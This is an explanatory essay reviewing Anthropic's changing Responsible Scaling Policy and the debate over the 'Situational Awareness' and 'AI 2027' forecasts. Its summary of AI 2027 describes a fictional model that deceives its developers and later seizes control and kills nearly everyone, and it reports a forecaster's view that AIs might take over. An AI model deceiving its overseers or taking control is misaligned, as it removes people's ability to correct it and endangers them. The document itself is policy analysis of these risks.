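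Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". That phrase fairly describes the original SB 1047 but not the amended version, since Amodei had told Newsom that the amended version left the details of each protocol to the company. SB 53 also leaves those details to the company, so how much it restrains companies depends on what they are willing to promise.

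### If a model can do this

Under the RSP, each stated level of ability required a matching set of safeguards. ASL-3 is the best example because Anthropic has had to use it. One trigger was a model that could "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic then had to meet a deployment standard and a security standard. To meet the first, it built classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. The second required it to protect the model weights from theft.

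Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It had decided that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 did clearly better on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, but it had not established that the model passed the threshold that requires them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* presents the safeguards as a precaution.

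It turned out to be very hard to judge whether a model had reached the threshold. By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that its models posed little biological risk, because the models passed most of the quick tests (Anthropic, 2026). Those tests could not show that the risk was high either, and stronger models were available by the time slower laboratory studies finished.

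The safeguards themselves were more successful. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited the policy with making Claude much more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions). The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and he doubted they would have given it without a written requirement. Karnofsky helped devise these policies and works on Anthropic's, so he is not a neutral judge. But he admitted he was unsure whether the result had justified the effort.

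### Changing the terms before the test

On the day Opus 4 came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, accused the company of breaking a promise in its first RSP to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The promise was meant to stop Anthropic from building a dangerous model before working out what the next one would require. Lovely could not find a definition of ASL-4 in the then-current policy.

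An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the company had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. After publication, the company added that it had defined the abilities that would trigger ASL-4. An Anthropic employee also said this on the forum, but one of the triggers the employee listed, a level of AI research ability, required only ASL-3 security. Lovely replied that the original promise also covered specific tests for warning signs, which were still missing. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic wrote in the policy only that more information on the ASL-4 safeguards would follow.

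Anthropic's records largely support Lovely. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company decided on 31 March 2025 "not to maintain a commitment" to define the next level's tests in advance. Anthropic considered the commitment needlessly complex because, in its view, dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat levels. Opus 4 therefore complied with the policy in force when it was released seven weeks later, but only because Anthropic had dropped the promise. On its public page of updates, Anthropic (2026) describes the March revision as "minor" and does not mention the dropped promise.

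Greenblatt found that Anthropic had made another change on 14 May, eight days before the launch. It had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by adding the exclusion for insiders that it later cited against Habryka. Greenblatt suspected that the exclusion could cover a large share of the technical staff. Criminals often break in by hacking an employee's account, so he doubted that a company could be well protected against them while ignoring what its employees could steal. He also wondered whether Anthropic had been about to miss the old standard, though he listed innocent explanations and thought the immediate danger was small.

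Anthropic's explanation was that a weapons disaster would probably involve many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. Greenblatt had some sympathy with that. But the same security standard would have to protect later models that could speed up AI research, which a rival would have much more reason to steal. In 2026, Karnofsky wrote that people had been confused about what ASL-3 security meant, and that the standard was not reasonably achievable under the more ambitious reading. His account makes the suspicion more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

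Greenblatt still thought other companies were doing worse. He thought OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to pass the weapons threshold and had much weaker protections. Zach Stein-Perlman, who compared the companies' written policies on the forum, had also preferred Anthropic's to OpenAI's. He considered ASL-3 reasonable, unlike OpenAI's thresholds. Anthropic also applied its rules to models used only inside the company, where OpenAI had almost no protections. But he agreed that Anthropic's policy would be at least as bad as OpenAI's if ASL-4 proved meaningless.

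### Dropping the promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer sets out ASL-4 safeguards. By Stein-Perlman's test, that removes much of Anthropic's advantage over the OpenAI policy he had examined. Anthropic promises in the new version to maintain its ASL-3 protections, publish a list of safety goals and issue a Risk Report every three to six months. It now recommends that the whole industry protect against theft by the most capable governments.

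Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong safety case, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are as good. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is the case critics worry about most. Anthropic added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

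Karnofsky said Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of passing the next thresholds within two years. Meeting the security requirements for those thresholds would probably have meant pausing, perhaps for years, while less careful companies continued. He said a voluntary pause had never been a core goal, and he wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of promising one.

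The text of the old policy gives Karnofsky some support. Williams and Freund traced an escape clause that at first applied only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But this clause was in a footnote, and several commenters had understood the policy as a firm promise to pause. One said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples.

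Critics had predicted much of this in the May 2025 argument over insiders. One expected Anthropic to revise either the policy or its tests whenever they got in the way of a release, and thought the whole exercise was for show. That prediction was only roughly right, since Anthropic changed the policy before the higher thresholds had blocked any particular model, and the work on classifiers counts against the claim that the exercise was for show. Another commenter came closer, predicting that Anthropic's leaders would do what they thought best, possibly by openly loosening the policy and citing other companies' weaker precautions, as they did nine months later.

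That commenter also expected promises of transparency "with some teeth". So far, enforcement is limited. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model of the two-years-in-one kind and omits important information, although since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one. Williams and Freund preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep, but they worried that the public would be much less alarmed if Anthropic admitted to unacceptable risk in a report than if it paused.

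A longstanding critic of such policies had wanted safety advocates to press governments to slow AI down directly, instead of first building tests and conditional promises. One former defender of the policies told the critic that this view had "aged better than mine". Karnofsky drew a different lesson, because he had seen even less political support for an immediate slowdown.

Another commenter asked him what kind of law would have prevented the change, since SB 53 already obliges companies to follow their frameworks. SB 53 could not have prevented it, because the law lets Anthropic decide what its framework contains. The company also now meets its legal duties through a separate document, so it can loosen the RSP without changing that document. The commenter thought the European Union's code of practice for AI came closer, because it allows a developer to proceed only if the risks are "acceptable",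 but noted that companies judge this with much the same methods as in their own safety policies.

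## How well did "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027" stand up to criticism?

Karnofsky's defence of Anthropic's new policy rested partly on a forecast. Forum members use "timeline" to mean a forecast of when AI will reach a stated ability, and two long pieces presenting such forecasts shaped the argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed, published the essay series "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in spring 2024, and four co-authors published "AI 2027" in April 2025.

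### A forecast with a policy attached

Aschenbrenner started from two trends. Companies had been roughly tripling the computing power used to train their best models each year, and better algorithms had been adding a similar gain, for a combined increase of about tenfold a year. He expected a further gain from turning chatbots into agents that can use a computer and work on long tasks. In four years, similar growth had led from GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compared to a smart high-school student. He thought another jump of that size by the end of 2027 could produce a model able to do an AI researcher's job.

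A company could then run millions of copies of the model, and he expected them to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He thought the need for computing power to run experiments would slow this process but not stop it. Vastly superhuman AI would follow before the end of the decade and give its owner a decisive military advantage. He argued that the United States therefore had to build it before China did, and he expected the government to take charge in 2027 or 2028 through something like the Manhattan Project.

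A reader can accept the trends but doubt that automation would speed up research so much. Several of the forum's critics accepted both claims but still thought a race unwise. Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed that superintelligence was probably years rather than many decades away, and that AI companies' security was poor. But he thought nobody knew how to control such a system, so winning the race would only mean being the first to build something fatal. The post *Against Aschenbrenner* argued that treating AI as a contest between nations makes a race more likely and pushes aside alternatives such as a moratorium.

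Another post called the essays nationalistic and close to propaganda. One reader, who also disliked Aschenbrenner's conclusions, complained that the post didn't argue that AGI was still far away. That was fair, since a forecast can have a political purpose and still be right. In November 2025, Richard Ngo made a more careful complaint, which would hold even if AGI arrived in 2027. He thought Aschenbrenner had made many choices that built a frame promoting a race, though he did not think individual statements in the essays were egregiously false. Ngo had wanted him to list the main considerations, weigh them and say what would change his mind.

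Other forecasters have moved towards Aschenbrenner's date for AGI, 2027, which he called "strikingly plausible". *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that experts' median date fell from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years. The post still places 2027 among the most aggressive forecasts, and of the dates it lists, only Elon Musk's, the end of 2026, is earlier. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI at 50% by 2033, and a survey of 2,778 AI researchers put it at 50% by 2040. These comparisons are approximate because the forecasters define AGI differently.

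### One story, two endings

*AI 2027* (April 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Kokotajlo wrote it with Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. In the story, OpenBrain uses its AI models to speed up its own research, China steals one of them, and by March 2027 the company has AI that writes code better than its best engineers. Later that year, its staff find signs that their newest model is deceiving them.

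The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using the model because China is close behind, and the AI gradually takes control and kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts the AI down and builds models it can understand better. Humanity survives, but a small committee ends up with enormous power. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praises the project but calls the race ending the only realistic one, because the slowdown ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles".

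The title *AI 2027* was a problem from the start. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander said that Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028, but the team had decided that rewriting the story to happen a year later would take too long. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* pointed out that the published medians for superhuman coding were 2028, 2030 and 2033, so by the forecasters' own estimates the warning would probably be discredited just before people needed it.

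One of the team replied that 2027 was roughly the modal (single most likely) year. The median can be later because the forecasts have a long tail of late dates. In one version of Lifland's model, the most likely year is 2027 but half the probability falls after February 2029. "AI 2027" disclosed the difference in its first footnote, but most people who heard about the scenario would have remembered its title.

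### Infinity after 45 months

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) described the model behind the date. The model forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding part of AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The definition also requires that the company can run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

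Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method used time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR had found that these horizons were doubling regularly. Lifland and Jurkovic started with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success in March 2025 and a first doubling that took 4.5 months. They gave a 40–45% probability to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

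The second doubling then takes 4.05 months, the third 3.645, and so on. These times form a geometric series, and even an infinite number of them adds up to a finite total:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The total is always ten times the first doubling time. With these figures, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, and after that the formula gives meaningless answers. Lifland and Jurkovic did not need the formula to work that far ahead, because they stopped the calculation when the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder.

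Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed widely about how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months of human work and Lifland's was 10 years, 80 times as long. With steady doublings, an AI would reach Jurkovic's threshold after about 45 months and Lifland's after about 73. With the shrinking doublings, it would take about 29 and 37 months, so their disagreement about the threshold would change the forecast by only eight months.

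The full simulation also allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which brought the dates closer on every curve, and for the time needed to make the coder fast and cheap. Lifland preferred a second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It estimated when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then added the estimated time to overcome the remaining difficulties, such as working in very large codebases.

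### The critique and the bounty

By June 2025 almost a million people had visited the AI 2027 website. That month titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a long critique of the forecast's timeline model and its code, calling the model "pretty bad".

Criticism focused mainly on AI 2027's superexponential curve. One of the original arguments for it was that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. As titotal pointed out, this would make progress look faster than it was, so it counted against the forecast. Another was that METR's trend had recently sped up, but many different curves speed up, so titotal fitted two such curves to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

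The curve was also insensitive to its starting point. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035 because the simulation also included slower curves. Lifland replied that anyone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also give the superexponential curve a lower probability. This is sensible advice, but users of the original code had to make that adjustment themselves.

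titotal also found differences between the code and the write-up. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores which predicted that AI would match the best human in 2026, but the simulation instead used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal first accused them of leaving these dates out of the write-up, then found them in a table and apologised. The model also had not produced the graph that Alexander and Kokotajlo had been sharing as a picture of the forecast. The graph's caption said each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%.

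Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty, apologised for the graph and dropped the argument about release dates. They still defended the curve, arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seems much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, since an AI that can manage a century of work has presumably learned most of what a longer project needs. titotal answered that, on the central figures, the horizon would grow from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks, and asked what could cause that so quickly.

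They also stood by their conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland had already revised the model in May, which moved his median for the simpler method from August 2027 to February 2029, mostly because the revision handled diminishing returns in research better. Under the revised models, the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 was still 25–40%. Without the superexponential curve, the weakest assumption, it was much lower but still above 10%. Their broad conclusion therefore held without that assumption, although the scenario would have been less alarming at those odds.

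### Does a flawed model beat none?

Lifland called the model the "least bad" one available and challenged critics to build a better one. Because the model was published, readers could see where the numbers came from and people like titotal could find the mistakes.

One commenter objected that forecasts shouldn't be judged relative to other forecasts. If the authors had chosen the functions and parameters to match their intuitions, the forecast showed what some well-informed people believed. That is worth knowing, but it is different evidence from a simple extrapolation of a measured trend. Lifland agreed that the number of freely chosen parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. He had hesitated to add a prominent disclaimer because outsiders might then dismiss the forecast altogether, and admitted that this could be motivated reasoning.

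Oliver Habryka, who had helped with many of the project's choices, thought critics had misunderstood the model's purpose. He compared it to a rough calculation in a blog post that checks that an idea isn't crazy. Kokotajlo said this was partly right but understated the modelling's role. The story's date originally came from his median and a crude early version of the second method. Later modelling helped push that median back to 2028, and he said the team would have rewritten the story if the results had ruled out 2027.

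In another reply, the team estimated that it had put about 5% as much effort into the timeline model as into the story. Almost none of the people who reviewed the story had looked at the model, and nobody had raised titotal's objections. Publishing the model was still better than hiding it, because an unexplained date would have been harder to criticise. But the team had presented the model to a huge audience as detailed research supporting the story, and it was too weak for that.

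### The dates move out and back

For most of 2025, events favoured the sceptics. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote on 20 August that he had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year. On that fast path, AI might by then have completed eight-hour tasks half the time, but it had not. METR's horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 over the longer term, which was somewhat faster but not a large jump. The 135-day rate, or 4.4 months, supports the initial doubling time in Lifland and Jurkovic's model, which was almost exactly the same, but not the model's assumption that doubling times would then shrink.

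In December the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, released a new model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before then. Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" was then late 2029. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. His earlier date of 2028 was for AGI, which should come after an Automated Coder, so his forecast had slipped by more than the gap between the two dates. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had contributed the 2033 median, later said that the authors had moved towards its position during 2025 and then "snapped back".

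Timelines shortened again in early 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder forward to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In the forum's thread on the update, a commenter who appears to be Greenblatt put his own medians close to Lifland's for an Automated Coder and for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. A reader took this to mean that the commenter's timelines were now shorter than at the start of 2025.

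AI Futures Project also graded its story. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) initially found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the story's pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%. At 75% of the story's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group was grading its own work, and the score depends on which measures it counts and how it combines them. But its predictions were specific enough to be proved wrong, and it reported which ones had failed.

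Then, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If METR was right, AI's contribution was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All the authors now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would also beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down.

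Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely confirmed METR's findings but objected that they concern only AI research. An AI that excels at research might still lack the data to master other fields, and METR's report contains no evidence on whether it could. This is a good reason to doubt the forecast for AI that beats experts at everything, but it does little to weaken the forecast for AI that can do AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected other reactions. Many were sceptical, but Paul Christiano thought AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

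As of December 2026, the dates in both forecasts look much better than most critics expected, though 2027 has not begun and nobody has yet announced a superhuman AI researcher. AI 2027's timeline model has done worse. In August the forecasters gave most weight instead to how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because they could not say what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. The replacement also did poorly, since even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that the group inferred from METR's report three months later.

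The idea of superexponential growth has regained some support. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that time horizons are already growing superexponentially on software tasks whose results are easy to check, because an AI that keeps noticing and fixing its mistakes can work for as long as it needs to. This supports Lifland's intuition about long tasks but not the 10% figure, and titotal had objected mainly to the choice of a particular curve.

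### The political story

AI 2027's political predictions have held up least well so far. In its chapter "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government brings the country's AI companies together in mid-2026 and makes computing power a priority. The authors concluded in August that this had not happened. They had also expected the leading American company to be secure against major criminal hackers and hostile insiders by then, but judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was. Their forecast of China's technical position was more accurate. The story put China's best models about six months behind, and one index showed a gap of about four months, which the authors thought was probably too small.

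Aschenbrenner's national project does not exist either, although the date he predicted for it has not passed. Both stories rely on a close race with a determined Chinese government to explain why America cannot slow down. If that government has not yet mobilised, an agreement may be more achievable than either story suggests. But in November the AI Futures Project warned that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself, so that opportunity could disappear quickly.

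The group now recommends nearly the opposite of what Aschenbrenner did. In a July 2026 report covered by Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen and co-authors proposed an international deal and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. In November the group called for an industry-wide pause to come first. The group's forecast dates are close to Aschenbrenner's, so these alone cannot settle whether to race. That depends much more on whether anyone could control the resulting AI and whether China would keep to a deal.
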